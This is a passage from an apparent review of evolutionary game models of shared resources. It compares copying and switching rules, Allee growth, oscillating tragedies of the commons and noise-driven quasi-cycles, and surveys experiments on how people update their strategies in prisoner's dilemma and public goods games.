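| 50% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Suppose the resource starts at 0.22 and half the players cooperate. The harvest is 1.0 per unit of stock and growth is only 0.94, so the resource begins to fall. Under copying, cooperation also declines, which raises the harvest rate, and the resource collapses. Under switching, 87% of the players who reconsider choose to cooperate. After about 0.3 units of time, 60% of the population cooperates, growth exceeds the harvest, and the resource recovers. Switching enlarges the safe basin because it raises cooperation when the stock is low, while copying lowers cooperation at every stock level.

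Switching makes the safe basin only slightly larger at these rates. If every combination of R and x is equally likely as a starting point, the resource survives from about 78% of them under switching and 76% under copying. Tu and colleagues report that the safe basin is consistently larger under switching. This is true of its size, but it does not contain every starting point that is safe under copying. If more than about 94% of players cooperate at first, the boundary is very slightly lower under copying. Copiers who rarely meet a defector keep cooperating, while some switching players defect because the stock is still above A. The advantage of switching is much clearer when e_D is between 2.03 and 3.9, where copying leads to collapse from practically every starting point.

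### What dividing by A does to the resource

Tu and colleagues conclude that the Allee effect can help or harm a shared resource. With A = 0.1, the resource survives a population of defectors that would exhaust it under logistic growth. This is surprising because an Allee effect should make a resource more fragile, but the growth formula explains the result.

Logistic growth per unit of stock is T(1 − R). The Allee formula multiplies this by R/A − 1, which is above 1 whenever R is above 2A. With A = 0.1, the Allee resource therefore grows faster than the logistic one at every stock above 0.2, and about nine times as fast when R is close to 1. Its peak growth rate per unit of stock is 2.03T, compared with T for the logistic resource, and its largest sustainable harvest is 1.26T, compared with 0.25T. As A approaches zero, the Allee formula's growth rate increases without limit, although it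 should approach the logistic rate as the Allee effect fades.

The Allee formula changes what "cooperator" and "defector" mean. Tu and colleagues still separate the two at a harvest of 1, as in the logistic model, but the most the resource can replace is now (1 − A)²/(4A), which equals 1 only at A of about 0.17. At A = 0.1, defectors who take 1.5 are harvesting sustainably.

The social dilemma also disappears at A = 0.1. In normalised units, each player earns 0.47 if everyone cooperates, because the resource settles at 0.94 and they take little of it, and 1.17 if everyone defects. Players under the switching rule, who hold back when the resource is scarce, earn 1.06 on average, which is less than the copiers, who all defect.

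Ecologists have a way to compare the two kinds of growth more fairly. Roques, Roques and colleagues (2009), in *A population facing climate change*, scale the Allee formula so that its peak growth rate per individual equals the logistic one. In the notation of the harvesting game, growth per unit of stock becomes

4T(1 − R)(R − A)/(1 − A)².

The peak is now T for every A. A population of defectors with e_D above 1 takes more than T, so copying leads to collapse from any start that includes a defector. The finding that defectors can coexist with the resource therefore depends on dividing by A.

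With the scaled formula, the condition for a sustained state under switching becomes √e_C + √e_D ≤ 2, which does not depend on A. With e_C = 0.5, switching can sustain the resource for e_D up to about 1.67, while copying can do so only up to 1.

| | Formula that divides by A, A = 0.1 | Scaled formula, A = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak growth per unit of stock | 2.03T | T |
| Highest e_D with a sustained state, copying | 2.03 | 1 |
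| Highest e_D with a sustained state, switching | 4.58 (stable up to 3.9 if T = 2) | 1.67 |
| Best outcome for e_D = 1.5, copying | R = 0.78, no cooperators | collapse |
| Best outcome for e_D = 1.5, switching | R = 0.82, 20% cooperators | R = 0.55, 50% cooperators |

For the running rates, the scaled formula widens the difference between the rules, because only switching can save the resource. It also shrinks the safe basin. With T = 2, an untouched resource survives under switching if half the players cooperate at first, but collapses if none do, because the defectors deplete it faster than they change their behaviour.

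Even the scaled formula gives faster growth than the logistic one at every stock above 0.30, because it matches only the logistic peak growth rate per unit of stock. If it matched the largest sustainable logistic harvest instead, its peak growth rate per unit of stock would be 0.40T for A = 0.1. Cooperators who take 0.5 would then exhaust the resource by themselves, and neither rule could prevent this without a lower e_C.

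## Copying while the resource changes, with and without chance

When players copy each other, scarcity can affect cooperation in two ways. It can change what the strategies earn, so that players who copy higher earners start copying cooperators once little of the resource is left. It can also change the copying rule, so that players imitate cooperators more readily when the resource is low, regardless of earnings. In the basic harvesting game, scarcity narrows the defectors' lead in earnings but never reverses it, and the copying rule stays the same.

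### Payoffs that reverse in a poor environment

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, model scarcity through its effect on payoffs. One payoff table applies in a rich environment (R = 1) and another in a poor one (R = 0), and at levels in between players earn a weighted average of the two. Defectors get the higher payoff in the rich environment, but cooperators can get the higher payoff in the poor one. For example, bacteria that release a costly nutrient-gathering enzyme may outgrow their competitors when nutrients are scarce and lose to freeloaders once the enzyme has made nutrients plentiful.

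Four numbers describe the incentives. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, give them memorable names:

- g_L is the gain from leading a gold rush, that is, from defecting in a rich environment where everyone else cooperates.
- g_F is the gain from following a gold rush, by defecting in a rich environment where everyone else defects.
- m_L is the gain from leading an environmental movement, by cooperating in a poor environment where everyone else defects.
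- m_F is the gain from following that movement, by cooperating in a poor environment where everyone else cooperates.

The cooperators' lead over defectors is then

π_C − π_D = (1 − R)[m_F x + m_L(1 − x)] − R[g_L x + g_F(1 − x)],

and the replicator equation gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D). Cooperators restore the environment at the rate θ and defectors degrade it at the rate 1:

dR/dt = εR(1 − R)[θx − (1 − x)].

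Here ε is the speed of the environment relative to copying. Unlike a fish stock, this environment never recovers by itself.

At a rest point with both strategies present and the environment between its extremes, restoration must equal degradation, so x = 1/(1 + θ). If cooperators restore twice as fast as defectors degrade, a third of the population cooperates. Payoffs have no influence on this share. They determine only the state of the environment,

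R = (m_F + θm_L)/(m_F + θm_L + g_L + θg_F).

Higher rewards for cooperating therefore produce a richer environment with the same number of cooperators, and more effective cooperators lead to fewer of them.

Whether the population stays at this point depends on what one more cooperator does to the payoffs. If it makes cooperating more attractive, small deviations grow. Differentiating π_C − π_D with respect to x at the rest point gives an expression with the same sign as

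g_F m_F − g_L m_L.

The rest point is stable if the two incentives to lead have the larger product and unstable if the two incentives to follow do. Three of the examples used by Weitz and colleagues, all with θ = 2, cover the possibilities:

| g_L | g_F | m_L | m_F | g_F m_F | g_L m_L | R at the rest point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.85 | 0.40 | Swings die out |
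| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Swings keep their size |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.67 | Swings widen |

*A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback* (Ito and Yamamichi, 2024) offers a way to picture the difference. At R = 0.40 in the first example, the averaged payoffs form a snowdrift game, in which the rarer strategy earns more, so the population moves back toward equilibrium. At R = 0.67 in the last example, they form a stag hunt, in which the more common strategy earns more, so the population moves further from equilibrium.

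### The oscillating tragedy of the commons

In the example with widening swings, the population ends up cycling close to four extreme states. Cooperators take over in a poor environment and slowly restore it. Defectors then spread through the rich environment and slowly degrade it, until cooperation earns the higher payoff again. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons and prove that the path approaches the edge of the state space, where each strategy in turn almost vanishes.

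Near each extreme state, one variable approaches its limit while the other moves away from its own. The four ratios of approach rate to departure rate multiply to g_F m_F/(g_L m_L), because ε and θ cancel. This product is 3 in this example, so once the swings are wide, each round takes about three times as long as the one before. The cancellation also explains why Weitz and colleagues find the same outcome whether the environment changes slowly or quickly.

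In a finite population, such swings cannot continue under pure copying, because a strategy that almost vanishes soon dies out. The environment then permanently degrades if the cooperators die out first, or recovers if the defectors do.

Oscillation requires that cooperating pay more in a poor environment whatever the others do. Weitz and colleagues also work out the other cases, keeping defection favourable in the rich environment:

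| Payoffs in the poor environment | Result |
|---|---|
| Defecting always pays more | Everyone defects and the environment collapses |
| Cooperating pays more only if most others cooperate | Everyone defects and the environment collapses |
| Cooperating pays more only if most others defect | Steady state with R above 0 if θm_L exceeds −m_F; otherwise collapse with some cooperators left |
| Cooperating always pays more | Steady state or lasting swings |

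In the second row, cooperators in a poor environment can do well as a majority and restore it, but defectors then invade and degrade it again, leaving a state where a lone cooperator gains nothing. Avoiding collapse from such starts therefore requires m_L to be positive, so that the first person to cooperate when everyone else defects is rewarded.

Ito and Yamamichi extend the analysis to rich environments that do not always favour defection. Four kinds of game in the rich environment and four in the poor one give 16 cases, many of them bistable. If g_L is negative, nobody gains by being the first to defect in a rich environment, so full cooperation there is stable. If m_L is negative, universal defection in a poor environment is stable too. When both are negative, the outcome depends on the starting point. They also find lasting oscillations when the rich environment is a snowdrift game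 or a stag hunt, but only if the two products are exactly equal. A slight change in payoffs makes the swings near the rest point grow or shrink.

### Resources that renew themselves

Tilman and colleagues show that the speed of the environment matters when a resource grows or decays on its own, as many do. They model a stock with logistic growth and a pollutant that decays. In both cases R moves towards the level that the current x would sustain, which damps oscillations, and the damping increases with ε. A lasting cycle around an unstable mixture still requires g_F m_F > g_L m_L, but ε must also be below a critical value.

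In one of Tilman and colleagues' pollutant examples, the incentives are g_L = 2, g_F = 1, m_L = 1 and m_F = 3, and R follows dR/dt = ε(x − R). The rest point is x = R = 0.58. Near it, the payoffs amplify deviations at the rate 0.065, and the pollutant's decay damps them at the rate ε. The cycle therefore occurs only if ε is below 0.065, which means the environment must change at least about 15 times more slowly than copying. Tilman and colleagues obtain the earlier model as a limiting case in which every part of the environment changes state at the same threshold value of x. When the thresholds differ, speed matters again, so the earlier model's independence from speed is specific to an environment without dynamics of its own.

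Competition between grasses and nitrogen-fixing legumes is expected to meet the conditions for cycles. Established plants spread more easily than the first invader, so the incentives to follow a change in strategy are larger than the incentives to lead one. Nitrogen also leaks slowly into the soil.

Ordinary harvesting does not meet them. Tilman and colleagues give each harvester an income proportional to the stock minus a cost of effort. In the harvesting game, suppose that effort costs 0.25 per unit of extraction, so that a player who extracts at the rate e earns (R − 0.25)e. Defectors earn more when R is above 0.25 and lose more when it is below. Apart from a constant factor for speed, copying gives

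dx/dt = (0.25 − R)x(1 − x).

If the population starts with both strategies and some of the resource, it settles at R = 0.25 with 75% cooperators. Under the same copying rule, adding a fixed cost of effort is enough for the resource to survive instead of being depleted. But both strategies earn zero at this point, because R equals the cost.

The payoff gap here does not depend on x, so the incentives to lead and to follow are equal and no cycle can arise. Adding a market price that falls as the catch grows does not produce cycles either, because the price affects all harvesters alike. Cycles do appear if a strategy becomes more efficient as more people use it and learn from each other, since this raises the incentive to follow.

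### The same payoffs under other rules

All of these results use the replicator equation, in which the response to a payoff gap is proportional to the gap. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) covers copying rules whose response is not proportional. One of these, the Fermi rule, can produce a limit cycle, which is a closed loop of fixed size that nearby paths approach, in cases where the replicator equation gives ever-wider swings.

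In the model with an environment that cannot recover by itself, setting g_L = 1, g_F = 0.5, m_L = 1, m_F = 4 and θ = 1 gives the incentives to follow a product of 2 and the incentives to lead a product of 1. Small swings then grow under both the replicator equation and the Fermi rule with β = 2. Under the replicator equation they keep growing. Under the Fermi rule, how fast a strategy spreads near the extreme states depends on tanh of each incentive, so the incentive of 4 counts as 1.00 and the incentives of 1 count as 0.76. This lowers the ratio of the products from 2 to 0.80, so wide swings shrink while small ones grow, and the population ends on a cycle between them.

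Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, replaces copying with logit choice in the same kind of model and analyses the rest points and their stability. Logit choice adds damping because the share of cooperators always moves towards the current probability of choosing cooperation. In the example above with g_L = 0.5 and m_F = 1.5, where copying under the replicator equation gives widening swings at any selection strength, logit players reach a steady state unless β exceeds about 22.

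### Copying that depends on the stock

*Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026), by Susanna Caruso and colleagues, makes scarcity act through the rule. A player meets a random other person and may take over that person's strategy, but ignores both incomes. Cooperators who meet a defector copy him at the rate νR′, and defectors who meet a cooperator copy him at the rate ν(1 − R′). Here ν is the speed of revision and R′ = R/(1 − e_C) is the stock relative to what full cooperation would sustain. Above that level, nobody starts cooperating. The difference between the two rates gives

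dx/dt = νx(1 − x)(1 − 2R′).

The resource grows logistically at rate b, which corresponds to T in the harvesting game. In the simulations, harvesting depends only on a player's own strategy, so dR/dt is the same as in the harvesting game.

A mixed population is at rest when R′ = 1/2. This means R = (1 − e_C)/2, and setting growth equal to harvest then gives

x = (2e_D − e_C − 1)/(2(e_D − e_C)).

For 0.5 and 1.5, the rest point is R = 0.25 with 75% cooperators, the same as in the example with a cost of effort. With R′ = 2R, the factor 1 − 2R′ equals 4(0.25 − R), so the two models have the same equation except for speed. You could not tell from records of the stock and of people's strategies whether scarcity acts through payoffs or through the rule, but you could tell from incomes. At the rest point, defectors earn three times as much as cooperators under the stock-dependent rule, whereas both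 earn nothing with the cost of effort.

This rule protects the resource better than the copying rule with w = 2R − 1. With b = ν = 1 and a start of 30% cooperators and R = 0.5, the resource falls to about 0.09 and then recovers, whereas under the earlier rule it is lost from the same start.

To check stability, let r and y be small deviations of R and x. With b = ν = 1,

dr/dt = −0.25r + 0.25y and dy/dt = −0.75r.

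Deviations from the rest point change like exp(λt) with λ² + 0.25λ + 0.1875 = 0, so λ = −0.125 ± 0.41i. They oscillate with a period of 15.2 units of time, and each oscillation is about 15% as large as the one before. If players revised their strategies at less than about a twelfth of this speed, the deviations would shrink slowly without oscillating. The rest point is stable for all permitted extraction rates.

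If players switch strategies in response to the resource without copying each other, the rest point is the same at these rates, but deviations die out five times as fast as under copying when b is 1. Players who switch on their own pull x directly towards its resting value. Under copying, x responds only to R, so only the resource's self-limitation damps deviations.

### Why no cycle exists without chance

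Caruso and colleagues use Dulac's criterion to rule out cycles farther from the rest point, which stability near that point does not exclude. They multiply both rates of change by 1/(R x(1 − x)), which changes the speed along each path but not its shape, and then check whether the rescaled flow spreads out or contracts.

- The rescaled rate for x is ν(1 − 2R′)/R. It doesn't contain x, so it contributes nothing.
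- The rescaled rate for R is growth minus harvest per unit of stock, divided by x(1 − x). As R rises, it falls at the rate b/(x(1 − x)).

The flow therefore contracts everywhere, so no closed loop can exist. The flow would run along such a loop without crossing it, so the total expansion inside would have to be zero, but the contraction makes it negative.

The term b comes from logistic growth. An environment that does not grow on its own has no such term, which is why it allowed closed loops.

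### Oscillations that chance keeps going

The result changes in a finite population. Caruso and colleagues simulate 200 players and a resource of 1,000 units, where each birth or harvest changes the stock by one unit and each switch of strategy changes the number of cooperators by one. Chance keeps pushing the population away from the rest point, and each time it returns through a damped oscillation. New disturbances arrive before the effects of earlier ones die out, so cooperation and the resource keep rising and falling. These swings have no exact period and are called quasi-cycles.

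Linearising the equations around the rest point gives the size and typical frequency of the random fluctuations. In this example, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points for cooperation and 0.04 for R, and the strongest frequency corresponds to a period of 15.1 units of time. With 20,000 players and 100,000 units, the standard deviation for cooperation would be only about 0.7 percentage points. By contrast, the swings in the oscillating tragedy of the commons come from the payoffs and do not shrink in larger populations.

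These quasi-cycles also end eventually, because copying still leads to an absorbing state. At 75% cooperators the defectors are closer to disappearing, and if they do, the resource settles at 0.5.

### Comparison with fish landings

Caruso and colleagues compare the model with national records of fish landings over 63 years. They start with 229 series, which include totals for regions and income groups, and keep 188. In 162 of these, the strongest frequency is one oscillation in 63 years, the lowest the record can resolve. In 11, including the total for low-income countries, it is two oscillations in 63 years. They attribute the difference to how fisheries harvest and adapt.

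| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rates e_C and e_D | 0.9 and 1.8 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Speed of revision ν, per year | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Resource units per harvester, K/N | 10,000 in the text, 100 in the figure caption | 100 |
| Period of the strongest oscillation for b = 1 | 63 years for K/N = 10,000, 61 for 100 | 31 years |

The discrepancy in K/N hardly affects the fit, since both values put the peak near one oscillation in 63 years. Caruso and colleagues attribute a high K/N to the few large operators of industrial fishing, but changing the ratio a hundredfold barely moves the peak, which weakens this part of their explanation. They also describe the high-income case as overdamped, which would mean a return to equilibrium without oscillation. But with b = 1 their parameters give a damped oscillation, with a peak at the very edge of what can be detected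 in the data.

The fit is weak evidence for the model. Any long-term trend would make one oscillation per record the strongest frequency, and landings grew over these decades as fishing expanded. The two groups of countries differ by one step on the frequency scale, and Caruso and colleagues chose the extraction rates and revision speed for each group to match. Their parameters for high-income countries also imply a stock at 5% of its unfished level, which landings alone cannot confirm.

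In a separate test, Caruso and colleagues compared each series with 100 artificial ones that had the same frequencies and distribution of values but were otherwise random. They found no significant difference for 186 of the 188 series. This is consistent with randomness in the fluctuations but does not identify its source, because weather, prices or changes in fishing rules could produce random fluctuations as easily as chance in who copies whom.

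### Fluctuations that stabilise coexistence

Chance can also have the opposite effect. In *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, Chen, Guan and Wu (2026) again use payoffs that depend on the environment. They assume that the amount people can use varies randomly around R, as when bad weather makes the same stock of fish harder to catch. The variation averages zero but still changes the average behaviour.

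The reason lies in the update rule, a Moran rule with fitness exp(sπ), where s is the selection strength. Suppose 80% of the population cooperates and both strategies earn the same on average. A cooperator is then the parent with probability 0.8. With the payoffs below and a standard deviation of 0.9 in availability, a fluctuation of one standard deviation in the cooperators' favour raises this probability to 0.849, and an equal one against them lowers it to 0.740. The average is 0.794, which is less than 0.8. When cooperators are a minority, the same calculation favours them. For weak selection, the correction to the payoff difference is

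(1/2 − x) s σ² D²,

where σ is the standard deviation of availability and D is how strongly the payoff difference depends on R. Fluctuations therefore push x towards one half.

For θ between 1/3 and 3, any amount of this noise makes swings die out if they would otherwise keep their size. Swings that would otherwise widen need stronger noise to die out. With g_L = 2, g_F = 2, m_L = 1, m_F = 2, θ = 1 and s = 0.1, the rest point becomes stable once σ exceeds about 0.68. In simulations with 40,000 players, stronger fluctuations consistently reduced the swings. Whenever all players had come to use the same strategy, Chen and colleagues reintroduced one player with the missing strategy to keep the process going.

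A σ of 0.68 is very large for a resource measured from 0 to 1. The rest point in this example is R = 0.43, so the available amount would be below 0 or above 1 nearly half the time, which the model allows. Stronger selection lowers the required σ, to about 0.22 for s = 1, but the formula was derived for weak selection.

The effect also depends on the copying rule. Under the Fermi rule, a favourable fluctuation and an equal unfavourable one cancel exactly when the average payoffs are equal, because tanh is symmetric around zero. Fluctuations then create no push towards one half and cannot stabilise an unstable rest point in this way. The Fermi rule and the exponential Moran rule give the same fixation probabilities when payoffs are steady, but respond differently when payoffs fluctuate.

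### Local resources on a lattice

In the models so far, all players share one environment. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback*, Chen, Guan and Wu (2025) give each site of a 400 × 400 lattice its own resource. A player's usable amount n is half his own site's resource plus an eighth of each of his four neighbours'. Cooperating then adds a total of μθ to the resources of these five sites, and defecting removes a total of μ. Half of the change is again at his own site.

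The players use a form of introspection with little error, rather than copying their neighbours. With the payoffs in the simulations, cooperating earns more if the fraction of cooperating neighbours exceeds 2n. On a fully depleted site with no cooperating neighbours, the two strategies earn the same, so the player cooperates half the time. Cooperation can therefore restart where a copier would have no cooperator to imitate.

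With θ = 2, the outcome depends on how quickly resources respond:

| Update rate μ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Lasting swings in cooperation and resources |
| 0.016 | Swings die out after several periods and clusters form |
| 0.04 | Swings die out sooner and clusters are smaller |

At the lowest rate, clusters of cooperators and defectors appear and disappear quickly, and the whole lattice passes through the four stages of the oscillating tragedy together. At higher rates, spirals form and then merge into moving clusters. Different parts of the lattice are then at different stages, so the averages hardly change.

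Faster resource change also ends the swings in a well-mixed approximation of the model, though at a different μ. This is probably because each player's choice depends on the local resource and immediately changes it, so the resource partly corrects itself, and a higher μ strengthens this correction. Clusters on the lattice further stabilize the steady state.

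## Which rules people follow in experiments

The models so far assume an update rule and work out its effect on cooperation, while experiments infer the rule from people's choices. How much an experiment can narrow down the rule depends on what players see between rounds. Showing players only their own earnings rules out imitation, whereas players who see everything could be following almost any rule.

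### Imitation on a small lattice

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tried to measure the copying rule directly. Their 400 biology students played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds in groups of 16. In 15 groups, players kept the same positions on a 4 × 4 lattice with no edges, so each had the same four neighbours throughout. In the other ten groups, the computer reshuffled the positions every round. Each round, a player made one choice that applied to all four neighbours. If he cooperated, he earned €0.30 from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from each defecting one. Defecting earned him €0.10 more from each neighbour. After each round, players saw their own and their neighbours' choices and earnings.

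With these payoffs, a cooperator at a straight boundary between clusters earns €0.90 and the defector facing it earns €0.70. Clusters of cooperators would grow if players always copied their best-paid neighbour, but no stable clusters formed in the experiment. About 70% of players cooperated in the first round, and cooperation then fell at about the same rate with fixed and with reshuffled neighbours. Players with fixed neighbours cooperated 27% of the time over the first 24 rounds.

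Copying the best-paid neighbour accounted for 62% of choices at the start. The unexplained share shrank by about 4% of its size per round, from 38% to about 15% at the end. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as a player, the player had no other strategy to copy, yet defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time (1,400 cases) and cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time (45 cases). Since a player choosing at random between the two strategies keeps the old one half the time, switching a quarter of the time corresponds to an exploration rate of 50%, far above the 1% or less that many models assume.

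Payoffs did matter, but not much. When Traulsen and colleagues fit the Fermi rule to all cases in which a neighbour had chosen differently, they get β = 1.20 with payoffs in euros. A player then copies someone who earns €0.40 more with probability 0.62, and someone who earns €0.40 less with probability 0.38. Fitting cooperators and defectors separately gives a different picture:

| Player's last choice | Neighbour with the other strategy earns | Probability of switching |
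|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | the same | 53% |
| Cooperated | €0.40 more | 59% |
| Defected | the same | 31% |
| Defected | €0.40 less | 23% |

A player's previous action made a bigger difference than a payoff gap of €0.40. The rates for that gap would balance at 28% cooperators, close to the 27% in the data.

Traulsen and colleagues also simulate players who copy their best-paid neighbour but choose at random with a probability that starts at 76% and declines. The simulations reproduce the average level of cooperation in the experiment, and with so much randomness it makes little difference whether neighbours are fixed. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the experiment, limits this conclusion to the time spans that experiments can reach. Also, "random" here means only that copying the best-paid neighbour does not explain the choice, and some other rule might explain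 it.

### Responding to what neighbours did

Jelena Grujić and colleagues reported a larger lattice experiment in 2010, with 169 players who had eight neighbours each. Each cooperating neighbour earned a cooperator 7 cents and a defector 10 cents, while defecting neighbours earned them nothing. According to *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2018), the experimenters wanted conditions as favourable to cooperation as possible. Under unconditional imitation, cooperators would take over, since a cooperator at a straight boundary earns 35 cents and the defector opposite earns 30. In the experiment, cooperation fell to a low level and stayed there. In 2012 Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a similar game with 1,229 people, some on a lattice and some on a scale-free network, and cooperation reached the same level on both.

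In these experiments, players' choices depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and hardly at all on what those neighbours had earned. Cooperating more when others do is called conditional cooperation. Here it also depended on the player's own last choice, so researchers call it moody conditional cooperation. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, describe it with three numbers, here written u, v and s:

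- After defecting, a player cooperates with probability u, whatever the neighbours did.
- After cooperating, he cooperates again with probability v + sf, where f is the fraction of neighbours who cooperated.

They count five independent experiments with this pattern, including one with visitors to a fair in Barcelona aged 17 to 87. A reanalysis of the data from the 4 × 4 lattice also found this pattern. The two descriptions of that experiment are compatible because payoff gaps and neighbours' choices are correlated. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns €0.30, and one with three earns €0.90. If each sees a defector who earns €1.00, the first is €0.70 behind and the second €0.10 behind. A player who ignores earnings and follows his neighbours' cooperation would stop cooperating more often in the first case, as if he were copying success.

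Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, distinguish three kinds of players: a majority of moody conditional cooperators, some who defect more than 80% of the time, and a few who cooperate more than 80% of the time. They show that such a mixture reaches the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

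A simplified calculation with only moody players suggests why. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles where

x = x(v + sx) + (1 − x)u.

For u = 0.2 and v = s = 0.4, this gives 29% cooperation. If a network helps cooperators find each other, so that the cooperating share of their neighbours is 10 percentage points higher, they cooperate again 4 points more often. Overall cooperation then rises only to 32%. Moody players ignore their neighbours' earnings, so a cluster of cooperators cannot spread as it does when players copy higher-earning neighbours.

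*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* (2021) found some evidence that people copy others who earn more. In its online experiment, this rule, called payoff-biased copying, fitted players' contributions better than copying the majority or copying people of high prestige. Players who saw how much their peers cooperated also cooperated somewhat less than those who did not see this.

### A learning model of moody cooperation

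It is not obvious why anyone would be a moody conditional cooperator, so Cimini and Sánchez simulate players who each start with their own u, v and s, play the game with their neighbours, and then revise these three numbers by an update rule. They try seven rules and compare the results with three experimental findings: the level of cooperation, the typical values of the three numbers, and the absence of a network effect.

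| Rule for revising u, v and s | Result |
|---|---|
| Replicator rule, Fermi rule with high β, death-birth, unconditional imitation | Cooperation depends on the network and often dies out |
| Copying a random neighbour, or the Fermi rule with low β | Cooperation stays near its starting level |
| Best response, in small steps | Everyone defects on every network |
| Reinforcement learning | About 30% cooperate on every network |

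Under reinforcement learning, a player compares his average payoff per neighbour with an aspiration level. He becomes more likely to repeat his last action if he earned more than that level, and less likely if he earned less. The change grows with the gap and with a learning rate. Only this rule makes u, v and s settle at stable values that agree with those estimated from the experiments. Adding permanent defectors lowers cooperation, to 25% if they are a fifth of the population, but does not change u, v and s for the other players.

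The result holds only if players' aspiration level lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With higher aspirations, about half the players cooperate. If aspirations are lower, players are satisfied with mutual defection, and cooperation survives only on fixed networks. When players adjust their aspirations to their recent income, the average aspiration stays in the middle range and about 20% cooperate.

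Cimini and Sánchez compare these simulations with totals and averages from the experiments, and do not fit the model to each person's sequence of choices. They find that reinforcement learning is the only one of seven candidates that produces the right overall pattern, which is weaker evidence than measuring how individuals learn.

### Learning from one's own payoff

Contributions usually decline over the rounds of a repeated public goods experiment. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) collected 237 such games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, and contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round. One explanation is that conditional cooperators find their groupmates less generous than they expected, so they contribute less. The other is that players are confused at first and gradually learn that contributing costs them money.

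Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, test how well three rules predict changes in contributions across three versions of the game. Under the payoff-based rule, a player keeps changing his contribution in the same direction if his income rose and reverses if it fell. Under another rule he judges success by what his groupmates earned, and under the third, conditional cooperation, by how much they contributed. Burton-Chellew reports in a PsyPost article, *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015), that the payoff-based rule was significant in all three versions and concern for groupmates' income in none. Conditional cooperation was significant only in the standard version, and disappeared when players also saw what their groupmates earned.

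*Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes three versions of the game. Each of 236 people received 40 coins per round and could put any number of them into the game, in randomly formed groups of four. In the black box version, the instructions said only that a mathematical function with a random component would convert the coins into an output, and players saw their own contribution and payoff. In the standard version, players knew the rules and also saw their groupmates' contributions. In the enhanced version, they saw their groupmates' payoffs as well.

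In the black-box version, players whose payoff had just fallen were about 12 percentage points more likely than other players to change their contribution. They also made larger changes and were more likely to return to their previous contribution if a change had gone badly. Players searched in the same way in the versions with full information.

Some black box players kept their contribution the same for two rounds, so any change in their payoff came from other people. They were 13 percentage points more likely to change their contribution after their payoff fell than after it rose. This matters for conditional cooperation because these players were reacting to their groupmates, although their instructions had never mentioned groupmates.

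People also seem to contribute less than they could even when contributing is in their own interest. In one version of the game, groups of four had a multiplier of 6.4, so each coin returned 1.6 coins to its contributor. Burton-Chellew reports that mistakes were as common in this version as in the ordinary game, although they hurt both the player and the group, which again suggests confusion rather than altruism. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people learn to increase their income even when their groupmates are computers that play at random.

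### Separating the two kinds of information

In the standard design, players see both their own payoff and their groupmates' contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, showed players these two kinds of information separately. Their 616 participants all knew the rules and played nine rounds in fixed groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6.

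| What players saw after each round | Groups | Decline in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 points |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 points |

Contributions fell almost twice as fast when players saw their payoffs in addition to their groupmates' contributions. Anyone who understands the game can work out his payoff from those contributions, so showing it should have made no difference. This is good evidence that learning from payoffs drives much of the decline in contributions.

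The evidence that people ignore their groupmates is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster among players who saw groupmates' contributions than among those who saw nothing. The difference is not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 2 points per round.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had everyone play one round with computers before the main game. Nobody could benefit from a contribution there, yet 82% contributed, and on average they gave 41% of their money. Only 25% correctly answered that the most profitable contribution does not depend on what others give. Players who wrongly believe that it does will follow their groupmates out of self-interest and look like conditional cooperators. In a survey afterwards, 54% said they had tried to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28%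 said they had tried to avoid unequal outcomes.

Learning about payoffs does not fully explain the decline in contributions either, since contributions jump up again after a restart. Both explanations also need some revision in light of *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020), by Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, which finds that people become less willing to match others' contributions as they gain experience. Disappointed expectations alone therefore cannot account for the decline.

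### How both readings can hold

Players in the network experiments paid little attention to their neighbours' earnings, while players in the public goods experiments paid attention to their own. These results mostly concern different payoffs, so they disagree less than they seem to about whether payoffs matter. Both count against rules in which a player copies people who earn more.

| Experiment | Own payoff | Others' choices | Others' payoffs | What predicted choices |
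|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, 4 × 4 lattice | shown | shown | shown | Own last choice, payoff gap (weakly) |
| Large network experiments | shown | shown | shown | Own last choice, neighbours' cooperation |
| Public goods, black box | shown | hidden | hidden | Changes in own payoff |
| Public goods, standard | shown | shown | hidden | Changes in own payoff, groupmates' contributions |
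| Public goods, enhanced | shown | shown | shown | Changes in own payoff |

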